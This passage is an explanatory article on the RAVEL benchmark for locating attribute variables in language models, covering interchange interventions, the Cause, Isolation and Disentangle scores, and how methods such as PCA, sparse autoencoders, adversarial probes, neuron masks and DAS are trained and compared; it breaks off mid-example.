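# Cause and isolation scores in ranking methods that locate causal variables in language models

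## What does it mean to locate a variable inside a language model?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and then predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens in between. Researchers in this field often claim that one variable, such as the continent a city lies in, is located in a certain part of a certain list, and that the model's answers depend on that part. If that is true and we overwrite the part with the value it takes for Tokyo, the model should start placing Paris in Asia but still give French as the language of Paris.

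Researchers use several families of methods to search for such parts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), to compare these methods.

### Hidden vectors and mixed neurons

The lists of numbers are hidden vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has one at every layer. Llama2-7B, the open-weight model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer does not write its vector afresh but adds to the one it receives:

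$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here h′ is the vector after the attention module has added to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the information already in the vector and often supplies stored facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls the equation to show that the vector at any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so it is the obvious place to look for a variable.

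Each number in the vector is called a neuron. Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, and changing it alters the model's behavior on all of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes two causes of polysemanticity.

One is that a model's variables may not line up with its individual neurons. Suppose a model stores two quantities, a and b, along perpendicular directions. If those directions line up with two neurons, one neuron holds a and the other holds b. If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron holds a − b and the other a + b, up to a common scaling factor. Both neurons now respond to both quantities, but rotating back recovers a and b exactly.

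The other cause is superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than its space has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had to fit five quantities into two dimensions. When the quantities were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When quantities are rarely active, such networks can represent more of them than they have dimensions, but the quantities then interfere with each other. A reading along one direction includes part of whatever lies along neighboring directions, and rotating the space does not remove this overlap. The effect is clear in the toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still list superposition in large language models among the field's hypotheses.

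The distinction matters when we want to change one variable without changing the others. If the variables are only rotated, we can do this by finding the right axes. If their directions overlap, moving along one direction also shifts a linear readout of the others, and some leakage may be unavoidable unless later layers filter it out.

### Features, featurizers and swaps

The neurons may be the wrong axes, so most methods first convert the hidden vector to new coordinates. The map that does this is called a featurizer, and ideally an inverse map can undo it. A feature is the set of new coordinates that a method proposes as carrying the variable, and the proposal can be wrong. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, uses the same scheme because it leaves open what the right units are. A featurizer can be a rotation, or a map that changes nothing, in which case the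 feature is a set of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the vector from a large set of mostly inactive coordinates, is an approximate featurizer. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than the benchmarks do, for any geometric structure in the vector space that predicts a concept and affects its expression.

One way to check a proposal is to train a probe, a classifier that tries to predict the variable from the hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe succeeds on information that, by design, has no effect on the output. To find out what the model uses, one has to change the hidden vectors and observe how the output changes.

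The standard way to do so is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It needs two prompts. The base input is the one the model will answer, for instance "Paris is in the continent of". The source input supplies a replacement value, for instance "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter runs the model on the source input, passes the hidden vector at "Tokyo" through the featurizer, and records the feature's value. Then the experimenter runs the base input, featurizes the vector at "Paris", overwrites the feature with Tokyo's value, maps the result back, and lets the model finish. With Π for the coordinates in the feature and Π̄ for all the rest, the new vector is

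$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(h_{\text{source}})_{\Pi},\ \mathcal{F}(h_{\text{base}})_{\bar{\Pi}}\big)$$

If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the feature contains information that determines which continent the model names. Huang and colleagues then repeat the swap on a base input such as "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", that is evidence that the feature doesn't affect language, whereas "Japanese" means that the swap changed more than the continent.

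For an example with the rotated pair of neurons, let a be the continent and b the language, with a = 1 and b = 3 for the base city and a = 5 and b = 1 for the source city. Swapping only the continent should give a = 5 and b = 3. If we ignore the scaling factor, the neurons hold a − b = −2 and a + b = 4 on the base input, and 4 and 6 on the source input. Copying only the second neuron from the source changes the base pair to −2 and 6, which decodes to a = 2 and b = 4. The continent has moved only a quarter of the way to its source value, and the language has changed when it should have stayed at 3. Rotating first, copying the coordinate for a, and rotating back gives the correct values, a = 5 and b = 3.

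Experimenters copy a value from a real second input, rather than setting the feature to zero, adding noise or picking a number, partly to keep the model's internal state realistic. Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions put a model into states that no input ever produces. A model's response to such a state is poor evidence about its normal operation, and Mueller and colleagues cite the same argument for copying. A copied value also has a known meaning. Tokyo is in Asia, so the experimenter can write down the correct answer before running the model, whereas nobody can say which continent an arbitrary number stands for. Similarly, the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) assigns meanings only to internal values that some input produces. Copying only partly avoids unrealistic states, because the copied part is realistic but the combined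 vector, part Tokyo and part Paris, may match no input.

Causal abstraction is the theory that explains how to use these swaps as a test. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the task might work, pairs each of its variables with a feature of the network, and makes the same swap in both. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. If the base's partial sum is replaced with the partial sum from the source input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after a swap at the place where the partial sum is thought to be stored, the hypothesis has passed one test. Agreement over many pairs of inputs makes the simple model a faithful summary of the network. For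 cities, the causal model is a table with one row per city and one column per attribute, and swapping the continent changes a single cell.

### The RAVEL dataset

RAVEL applies this test to facts about five types of entity. The full dataset can be used with any model, and Huang and colleagues selected a subset of it for their experiments on Llama2-7B.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities: full / Llama2-7B | Prompt templates: full / Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B accuracy |
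|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 / 800 | 150 / 90 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 / 600 | 100 / 60 | 94.3% |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 / 600 | 60 / 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, color, size, texture | 563 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 94.3% |
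| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 / 400 | 50 / 30 | 96.4% |

By design, some attributes are more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not vice versa. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, though their answers look similar because both are numbers. The number of possible answers also varies, from two for an object's texture to 986 for a verb's past tense.

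The prompts come in two kinds. Attribute prompts mention an entity and call for one of its attributes, either in plain words ("Paris is in the continent of") or as an unfinished line of JSON, a format for structured data. Some begin with worked examples. Neutral prompts are Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity without calling for any of its attributes. A base input is always an attribute prompt, because the model has to give a checkable answer. A source input can be either kind. Neutral sources are useful because they don't indicate which attribute will be needed, whereas worked examples can reveal it before the entity's name appears. The value copied from a neutral source therefore has to come from what the model represents about Tokyo in general.

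Each test example combines a base input, a source input, a target attribute and the correct answer after the swap. That answer is the source entity's value if the base input asks about the target attribute, and the base entity's own value if it asks about anything else.

All the swaps take place in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name (Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into two tokens, the last of which is "is"). Earlier work suggests that information about an entity gathers there. Huang and colleagues call this restriction a simplification to get baseline results, and note that attributes may span several tokens or layers. A poor result at this site therefore does not rule out a good feature elsewhere in the model.

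RAVEL splits its data in two ways to test two kinds of generalization. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. In the Context setting, linear probes that Huang and colleagues trained on vectors from layer 7 read nearly every attribute perfectly, including longitude. On cities absent from the training data, probes got the continent right 96% of the time but the longitude only 13%. A method can do well in the Context setting by memorizing each city's position in the vector space, so success in the Entity setting is better evidence that a feature captures the attribute itself.

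The Llama2-7B instance keeps the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate, 2,800 entities in all. For cities, this yields about 15,000 test pairs in the Entity setting and 33,000 in the Context setting. Huang and colleagues filter the data because they want to explain why the model succeeds, and because methods might differ in how they handle its mistakes. The unaltered model is still 97.1% accurate on city prompts rather than perfect, so an intervention that changed nothing would score slightly below 100% on the attributes it was supposed to preserve.

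That idle intervention preserves every attribute but never changes Paris's continent to Asia. At the other extreme, copying Tokyo's entire vector may well change the continent, but it is liable to change the language, country and time zone too. A swap can therefore fail by changing too little or too much, and RAVEL has a separate score for each failure. Cause measures whether the target attribute changed, and Isolation measures whether the others stayed the same. Methods differ in which way they tend to fail, and it is an open question how much their ranking reflects what they have found in the model and how much it reflects the choice of score.

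## How are the cause and isolation scores computed?

Each RAVEL score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the right answer. The right answer is the source entity's value for Cause and the base entity's value for Isolation (Iso).

### The three formulas

Let A be the target attribute and F the feature that a method proposes for it. The base input x mentions an entity E, the source input x′ mentions an entity E′, and A with a subscript is the value of the attribute for that entity. If A is the continent, its value is Europe for Paris and Asia for Tokyo. II(F, x, x′) is the model's answer to x after an interchange intervention has set F to the value it takes on x′. Huang and colleagues define the Cause score as

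$$\text{Cause}(A,F)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[\,\text{II}(F,x,x')=A_{E'}\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 otherwise. 𝔼 denotes the average of this value over all test pairs whose base input asks for A.

Isolation brings in the other attributes. Let 𝒜 be the set of all attributes of the entity type, A\* any attribute except the target, and x\* a base input that asks for A\*. Then

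$$\text{Iso}(A,F)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\in\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}}\mathbb{E}_{(x^*,x')}\big[\,\text{II}(F,x^*,x')=A^*_{E}\,\big]$$

The swap still copies F, the feature for the target. The formula finds the share of preserved answers for each other attribute separately and then averages those shares, of which there are five for cities. The Disentangle score is the midpoint of the two:

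$$\text{Disentangle}(A,F)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A,F)+\text{Iso}(A,F)\big]$$

When the experimenter copies the continent feature from Tokyo to Paris and the prompt asks for the continent, "Asia" is a success for Cause and "Europe" is a failure. If the prompt asks for the language instead, "French" is a success for Isolation and "Japanese" is a failure.

The same pair of inputs can test either cause or isolation, depending on the target. In an example that Huang and colleagues publish with their code, the base input asks for Tokyo's country and the source input mentions Vancouver. The example lists two correct answers, "Canada" if the swap should change the country and "Japan" if it should not.

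Huang and colleagues average a method's Disentangle scores over the attributes of each entity type, then over the five types, to get its overall score. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two scores and their midpoint to test a method in which a second network chooses where to intervene. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, also uses both scores and their midpoint. Mueller and colleagues instead combine the two tests in the data, where half of the pairs use questions about the target attribute and half use questions about the others.

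Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation, so Cause counts as much as all the non-target attributes combined. For a city, each of the five non-target attributes makes up a tenth of the Disentangle score. If a feature for country always changed the language as well, but was otherwise perfect, it would score 100% on Cause, 80% on Isolation and 90% on Disentangle.

### Ten swaps worked by hand

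The swaps in this table are invented. The target is always the continent, and the only other attributes are language and country, to keep the table short.

| | Base city | Source city | Question | Right answer | Model's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Tokyo | Continent | Asia | Asia | Yes |
| 2 | Cairo | Lima | Continent | South America | South America | Yes |
| 3 | Toronto | Nairobi | Continent | Africa | North America | No |
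| 4 | Madrid | Seoul | Continent | Asia | the | No |
| 5 | Paris | Tokyo | Language | French | French | Yes |
| 6 | Rome | Beijing | Language | Italian | Chinese | No |
| 7 | Madrid | Lima | Language | Spanish | Spanish | Yes |
| 8 | Berlin | Seoul | Language | German | German | Yes |
| 9 | Cairo | Lima | Country | Egypt | Egypt | Yes |
| 10 | Toronto | Nairobi | Country | Canada | city | No |

The Cause score, computed from rows 1 to 4, is 2 out of 4, or 50%. For Isolation, the language is right in 3 rows out of 4 (75%) and the country in 1 out of 2 (50%), so the score is the average of the two, 62.5%. Pooling the six rows would give 4 out of 6, or 66.7%, because language has more rows and would count more than country. The Disentangle score is (50 + 62.5) / 2 = 56.25%.

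We can also score two extreme interventions on the same rows. If the swap does nothing and the model knows every fact, rows 1 to 4 all fail and rows 5 to 10 all succeed, so Cause is 0%, Isolation is 100% and Disentangle is 50%. If the swap turns the base city into the source city in every respect, rows 1 to 4 all succeed and rows 5 to 10 all fail except row 7, because people in Madrid and Lima speak the same language. Isolation is then 12.5% and Disentangle is 56.25%. The invented method gets the same Disentangle score, although it kept French as the language of Paris.

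### An intervention that does nothing

On the real benchmark, an intervention that changes nothing should get a Disentangle score of about 48%. The score is slightly below 50% because Llama2-7B makes some mistakes even without an intervention. The intervention's Isolation score should roughly equal the model's accuracy, which averages 95.4% over the five entity types, and its Cause score should be close to zero. The 48% is calculated from the definitions; Huang and colleagues do not report this baseline.

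The table compares the calculated figure with published Disentangle scores for three methods in the Entity setting, where the test entities were not used to fit the method. PCA rotates the vector onto the directions along which it varies most, and the adversarial probe searches for the subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

| Entity type | Doing nothing (calculated) | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Adversarial probe |
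|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 48.6 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 48.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 47.2 | 36.0 | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| Verb | 47.6 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 41.9 |
| Physical object | 47.2 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Occupation | 48.2 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
| Average | 47.7 | 39.5 | 48.6 | 48.8 |

Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the whole vector regardless of the target, which averaged 40.5. So PCA and full replacement both did worse than leaving the model unchanged, and the sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe did about one point better.

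Even that point is doubtful, because the calculated baseline may be a little low. For laureates' birth years, a neuron mask (a method that learns which individual neurons to swap) scored 0.3 on Cause and 98.6 on Isolation. The mask had almost no effect, yet its Disentangle score was 49.5, more than two points above the calculated figure for laureates. The model is probably more accurate on some attributes or test pairs than its overall accuracy suggests. Sun and colleagues tested another intervention with almost no effect, on cities in a different model, Llama3-8B, and it scored 0.8 on Cause, 97.4 on Isolation and 49.1 on Disentangle.

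However, a method that scores near 48 can still have some effect. The sparse autoencoder's feature for a city's continent changed the continent in 15.2% of tests and preserved the other attributes in 82.5%, for a score of 48.9.

Huang and colleagues report a single run of each method, so differences between their scores may also reflect chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's version of RAVEL five times on the same sparse autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The Cause score averaged 67.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Chanin calculates that two single-run Cause scores must differ by about 7.5 points before the difference is reliable. The Disentangle score, which is the average of Cause and Isolation, had a mean of 70.6% and a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Isolation must therefore have fallen by about as much as Cause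 rose.

Huang and colleagues describe trying all 32 layers and reporting the best result, but their appendix lists only layer 16 for city attributes and layer 7 for all others. This explains how a method could score below the do-nothing baseline. With all 32 layers to choose from, every method should at least match that baseline, because a swap at the city's token after the last layer cannot affect the answer, as no attention module is left to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

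### Why replacing everything doesn't score higher

Full replacement and doing nothing have something in common: neither depends on which attribute is the target. This puts a limit on the Disentangle score. Take pairs in which the two entities have different values for the attribute in question. After the swap, the model gives the source's value in a share s of cases, the base's value in a share b, and something else in a share d. The three shares add up to 1. When we average over all the attributes, each of them serves as the target and as a bystander, so Cause comes to s and Isolation comes to b. Therefore

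$$\text{Disentangle}=\frac{s+b}{2}=\frac{1-d}{2}$$

If an intervention doesn't depend on the target, the split of its answers between source and base doesn't affect its score. It can score above 50% only if some pairs share a value, and each percentage point of answers that match neither entity lowers its score by half a point.

Full replacement scored 40.5, so its Cause and Isolation scores add up to 81. By this reasoning, at least 19% of the model's answers matched neither entity, if the two tests use similar pairs. The model's ordinary mistakes explain perhaps five of those percentage points. The rest probably arise because putting one city's vector into a prompt about another often disrupts the model's computation.

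Full replacement can still score above zero on Isolation for two reasons. First, it doesn't remove every trace of the base entity. The swap changes only the last token of the name, at one layer. The earlier part of "Paris" remains, and attention may already have passed some information about the city to later tokens, so the model can sometimes still answer "French". Second, some pairs of entities have the same value.

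### Pairs that share a value

If the base city is Madrid and the source city is Lima, the right answer for language is Spanish whether or not the swap changed the language. Such a pair counts as a success for Isolation unless the swap damages the answer. If a fraction e of the Isolation pairs share a value and all of these succeed, a method that preserves the answer in a fraction p of the rest has an Isolation score of e + (1 − e)p. With e at 25% and p at 50%, the score is 62.5%, although the method preserves the attribute in only half of the pairs whose values differ.

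How often this happens depends on how many values an attribute has. With k possible values, two random entities have at least a 1/k chance of sharing one, and a higher chance if some values are more common than others. For physical objects, that means at least 50% for texture (soft or hard), 25% for size (four units of length) and 3% for biological category (29 values). When color is the target, even a swap that turned the base object completely into the source object would score at least 26% on Isolation. For verbs, the same kind of swap would score close to zero because hardly any two verbs have the same past tense or definition.

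The published formulas do not exclude pairs that share a value, and the documentation gives no rule for them. The results suggest that Huang and colleagues left such pairs in the Isolation test. PCA tends to pick much the same leading components whatever the target, so it behaves somewhat like full replacement. Its Isolation score averages only 4.0 for verbs. For laureates, it is 4.3 when gender is the target, but between 22 and 31 when gender is one of the four attributes to preserve. Most Nobel laureates are men, so both entities in a pair usually have the same gender. An attribute that nearly always passes adds a little under 25 points to an average over four attributes, which is about the difference between the laureate scores.

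The Cause test seems to leave these pairs out. The neuron mask for an object's size scored 98.0 on Isolation and 2.0 on Cause, and the sparse autoencoder scored 95.0 and 3.0. At least a quarter of random pairs share a size, and an intervention that changes almost nothing would have passed on those. Cause scores of 2 and 3 make sense if the test contained few or no such pairs. Otherwise, both methods must have made the answers about size wrong while leaving everything else intact, which seems very unlikely.

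The example counts that Sun and colleagues list for their own experiments are less clear. Gender has 854 training examples for Cause and 8,930 for Isolation, as expected if same-gender pairs were missing from Cause. But texture, which has only two values, has 14,666 examples for Cause and 8,821 for Isolation, so the shortage in gender may have another explanation.

The do-nothing baseline is about 48 if the Cause test omits these pairs. It would be higher if the test included them, because doing nothing would then earn some credit on Cause too.

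### Answers that match neither entity

In row 4 of the invented table, the model outputs "the" when asked for a continent, which fails the Cause test because it is not the source's value. In row 10, it outputs "city" when asked for a country, which fails the Isolation test because it is not the base's value. A swap that breaks the model's answers therefore scores poorly on both tests. For instance, when Sun and colleagues replaced the network that encodes the target attribute with a simple vector lookup, their method fell to 15.1 on Cause and 46.9 on Isolation. Its Disentangle score was 31.0, far below the score for doing nothing.

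The scores don't show how a swap failed. In rows 3 and 4, one swap left the continent unchanged and the other produced nonsense, but both count as zero for Cause. Likewise, "Chinese" for Rome and "city" for Toronto are equally wrong for Isolation, though only the first shows that the feature carries information about another attribute. To tell these cases apart, one would have to report the shares of source, base and other answers separately.

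Using a sparse autoencoder can lower both scores even when the method chose the right feature. The autoencoder reconstructs the vector with some error, which enters the model along with the swap and can make the model's answer wrong. Rotations and neuron masks avoid this problem because they have exact inverses, so they return the original vector when nothing is swapped.

Strict matching can also reject a reasonable answer that is worded differently. When Huang and colleagues measured the unaltered model's accuracy, they accepted latitudes and longitudes within 2 degrees and allowed for variant transcriptions of a verb's pronunciation. They checked definitions and job duties by hand because these have many acceptable wordings. For most other attributes, they compared the model's output directly with the listed value.

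## How does each method find a feature, and which score does it train for?

Every method compared on RAVEL produces a featurizer and a set of coordinates to swap, but their training objectives differ. In Huang and colleagues' setup, distributed alignment search (DAS) and the neuron mask (DBM) train on the Cause test alone, while their multi-task versions train on Cause and Isolation together. PCA, sparse autoencoders and the adversarial probe train on neither test, because their losses don't depend on the model's answer after a swap.

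| Method | New coordinates | What picks the coordinates to swap | Exact inverse | Score in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions of greatest variance | A classifier that predicts the attribute | Yes | Neither |
| Sparse autoencoder | 16,384 mostly inactive features | A classifier that predicts the attribute | No | Neither |
| Adversarial probe | A learned subspace and the rest | Failure of a classifier once the subspace is gone | Yes | Neither |
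| Neuron mask (DBM) | The neurons themselves | Swaps that should change the answer | Yes | Cause |
| DAS | A learned subspace and the rest | Swaps that should change the answer | Yes | Cause |
| Multi-task DBM | The neurons themselves | Swaps that should and should not change it | Yes | Both |
| Multi-task DAS | A learned subspace and the rest | Swaps that should and should not change it | Yes | Both |

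The last column covers only training. Huang and colleagues also used the score on development data to choose the setting that controls the size of each method's feature. So even PCA was tuned somewhat toward both tests, but only through a choice among four penalty strengths.

### PCA and sparse autoencoders

PCA starts from the model's hidden vectors for the training prompts. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. Multiplying a vector by the matrix of these directions gives its new coordinates, and multiplying those by the transpose restores the original. Huang and colleagues also rescale every neuron to zero mean and unit variance beforehand and undo this after the swap.

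None of this uses labels, so it doesn't identify which components correspond to an attribute such as continent. To find them, Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components. Its loss includes an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to zero. The components whose weights stay above a small threshold become the feature.

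The results table in the RAVEL paper lists the supervision for PCA and sparse autoencoders as "None". The featurizers are trained without labels, but the classifier that selects the features needs a continent label for every training city.

The classifier looks for coordinates that help to predict the attribute, even if the model doesn't use them or they also carry other information. For example, a coordinate that is high for French cities and low for all others helps to predict "Europe", so the classifier may select it for the continent, but swapping it could also change the country and the language. The penalty also seems to favor the leading principal components, because they take larger values and so need smaller weights. That may be why the selected components largely coincided with the leading ones, however many the classifier kept.

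A sparse autoencoder replaces the rotation with a larger set of coordinates. It computes features **f** from the hidden vector h and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{f}=\text{ReLU}\big(W_1(h-b_2)+b_1\big),\qquad \hat{h}=W_2\mathbf{f}+b_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The W's and b's are learned, and the training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2+\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

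The first term is small if the rebuilt vector is close to the original, and the second is small if few features are active. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. These autoencoders expand the 4,096 neurons of Llama2-7B into 16,384 features.

The extra coordinates may help under superposition, where no rotation can give each quantity its own axis but a larger set of features might. However, they make the inverse only approximate. The same kind of classifier used with PCA chooses the features for an attribute. Neither the autoencoder's loss nor the classifier's depends on what the language model does with the rebuilt vector.

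### The adversarial probe

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, developed this method for a different purpose. They wanted to delete information, such as gender, from word vectors so thoroughly that no linear classifier could recover it. They set this up as a game between a classifier θ and a matrix W, whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length one. In the form that Huang and colleagues use, the game is

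$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{W}\ \sum_{x}\text{CE}\big(\theta^{\top}(I-W^{\top}W)\,h,\ A_{E}\big)$$

The product WᵀWh is the part of h in the subspace spanned by the rows of W, so (I − WᵀW)h is what remains after removing it. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 1.6 when it is 20%. The classifier is trained to lower the loss by reading the attribute from the remainder, and W is trained to raise it by deleting the information the classifier uses.

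The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, so gradient steps lead out of the permitted set. Ravfogel and colleagues enlarge the set to include all such averages, which is why the method's full name contains the word "relaxed". They alternate between a step for the classifier and a step for the projection, and after each round they move the matrix back to the nearest point in the enlarged set.

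Huang and colleagues use the eraser to find features. If deleting a subspace prevents the classifier from predicting the continent, the subspace must contain the information the classifier used, so they take it as the continent feature and swap it between cities. The featurizer is a rotation whose first k axes span the subspace.

The labels here are attribute values, and the language model only supplies the vectors. The method favors leaving other attributes unchanged only indirectly, through the choice of k. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest k that stops the classifier from predicting the attribute, to limit the damage to the vectors. Huang and colleagues instead tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 and kept the value with the best Disentangle score on development data, usually 32 or 128 for attributes that a linear classifier could predict well.

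### The neuron mask

The neuron mask is the simplest method that trains on swaps. Its featurizer changes nothing, so the coordinates are the neurons. The method learns one number per neuron, collected in a vector m, and uses it to mix the base vector h with the source vector h′:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\circ h+\sigma(m/T)\circ h'$$

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A neuron keeps its base value at 0 and takes the source value at 1. Gradient descent needs intermediate values, but the final feature has to be a definite set of neurons. The temperature T therefore falls during training, from 0.01 to 0.0000001 in RAVEL, which pushes the values toward 0 or 1. A neuron with m = 0.01 starts out 73% swapped and is more than 99.9% swapped by the time T reaches 0.001.

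The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}=\text{CE}\big(\text{answer after the swap},\ A_{E'}\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Its first term is a smooth version of the Cause score. If the base input is a question about Paris's continent and the source input is about Tokyo, the term is small when the model gives "Asia" a high probability. Training uses backpropagation through the language model to compute how each mask entry affects that probability, while the model's weights stay fixed.

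The second term keeps the mask sparse. This may help isolation a little, because swapping fewer neurons is less likely to disturb other attributes. But no training example tests another attribute, so the loss doesn't penalize a neuron that carries both continent and language more than one that carries only the continent.

### Distributed alignment search

DAS also trains on swaps, but it can choose directions that don't line up with neurons. Researchers studying causal abstraction had been searching through candidate locations by brute force and had assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to overcome both limits.

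Geiger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that computes "and" for two inputs. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. As in the earlier example of continent and language, copying one neuron gives the wrong result, but undoing the rotation before copying gives the right one.

In this network we know the angle. In a language model, DAS has to learn the rotation. A full rotation of 4,096 neurons has almost 17 million entries, but the swap involves only the first k axes. Huang and colleagues therefore learn just those axes, as the rows of a matrix W like the probe's, and compute

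$$h_{\text{new}}=(I-W^{\top}W)\,h+W^{\top}W\,h'$$

The swap replaces the base vector's part in the subspace with the source vector's part. The same formula can be written as h + WᵀW(h′ − h), which shows that the base changes only within the subspace. If k is 4,096, the swap replaces the entire vector.

The training loss is the Cause term alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A,F_A)=\text{CE}\big(\text{II}(F_A,x,x'),\ A_{E'}\big)$$

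Here F_A is the feature for attribute A, and every base input x is a prompt for A. The subspace may encode the language along with the continent without raising the loss, and only its size limits how much else it can encode. Huang and colleagues tried the same four values of k as for the probe. For DAS and its multi-task version, the larger values, 512 or 2,048, usually gave the best Disentangle score on development data. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced this kind of search with Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size of the subspace during training using a mask over the rotated coordinates.

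Some versions of DAS handle several variables at once. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an invertible map that divides the hidden vector into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect behavior. Huang and colleagues learn a separate W for each attribute, so the subspaces for country and language can overlap.

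Training on swaps is slow because every example requires a run of the language model. With k = 128, DAS took about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder processed 100,000 stored vectors in about 100 seconds.

### Adding isolation to the loss

Multi-task DAS and multi-task DBM, which Huang and colleagues proposed along with the benchmark, keep the same swaps and add questions about the other attributes. For any attribute A\* other than the target, with a base input x\* that asks for it, the new term is

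$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*,F_A)=\text{CE}\big(\text{II}(F_A,x^*,x'),\ A^*_{E}\big)$$

This term is small if the model still gives French as the language of Paris after the continent swap. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disentangle}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A,F_A)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\in\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*,F_A)$$

The Disentangle score uses these same weights, so the multi-task methods train on a smooth version of the score RAVEL uses to rank methods. They are still tested on new entities or new templates, but any advantage they have on that score may come partly from training for it.

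Neither term would be enough by itself. A mask could minimize the isolation term by swapping nothing, and DAS, which has to swap k dimensions, could choose ones in which the cities hardly differ. The isolation term also replaces the mask's sparsity penalty, since swapping unnecessary neurons already raises the loss. Plain DBM worked best with a penalty weight λ of around 0.001, but multi-task DBM generally did better with no penalty.

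An earlier experiment shows how much the second demand can change what a method finds. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, trained a mask over whole components of LLaMA-13B, its 1,640 attention heads and MLPs. The model had to add or subtract variables whose values the prompt supplied. Davies and colleagues wanted to find the components that copy the value of the variable x to the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer.

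They set two requirements for the swap. If the source prompt has a different value of x, the swap should produce the source's answer. If the source prompt has a different operation, minus instead of plus, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, because the value of x is the same. They trained one mask on only the first requirement and another on both, and tested each on held-out problems.

| Mask trained on | Answer changes with x | Answer unaffected by the operation |
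|---|---|---|
| No swap | 18% | 91% |
| First requirement only | 93% | 11% |
| Both requirements | 84% | 82% |

Each mask selected ten components, but the two sets had only one in common. The first set contained ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, and the second contained nine attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP. Davies and colleagues suggest that the late MLPs write the finished result of the calculation. Copying them brings over the source's answer, regardless of why that answer differs. A mask trained only to change the output can do so without finding the variable.

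The second mask also worked on multiplication, which was not in its training data. It scored 84% on the first requirement and 91% on the second, while the other mask scored 82% and 13%.

### A two-dimensional example

Training with the two losses can lead to different features even when both lead to the right part of the model. Suppose a hidden vector has two neurons, and later layers read the target attribute by taking the vector's dot product with a = (1, 0) and another attribute by taking its dot product with b = (0.6, 0.8). The source vector minus the base vector is (2, 1).

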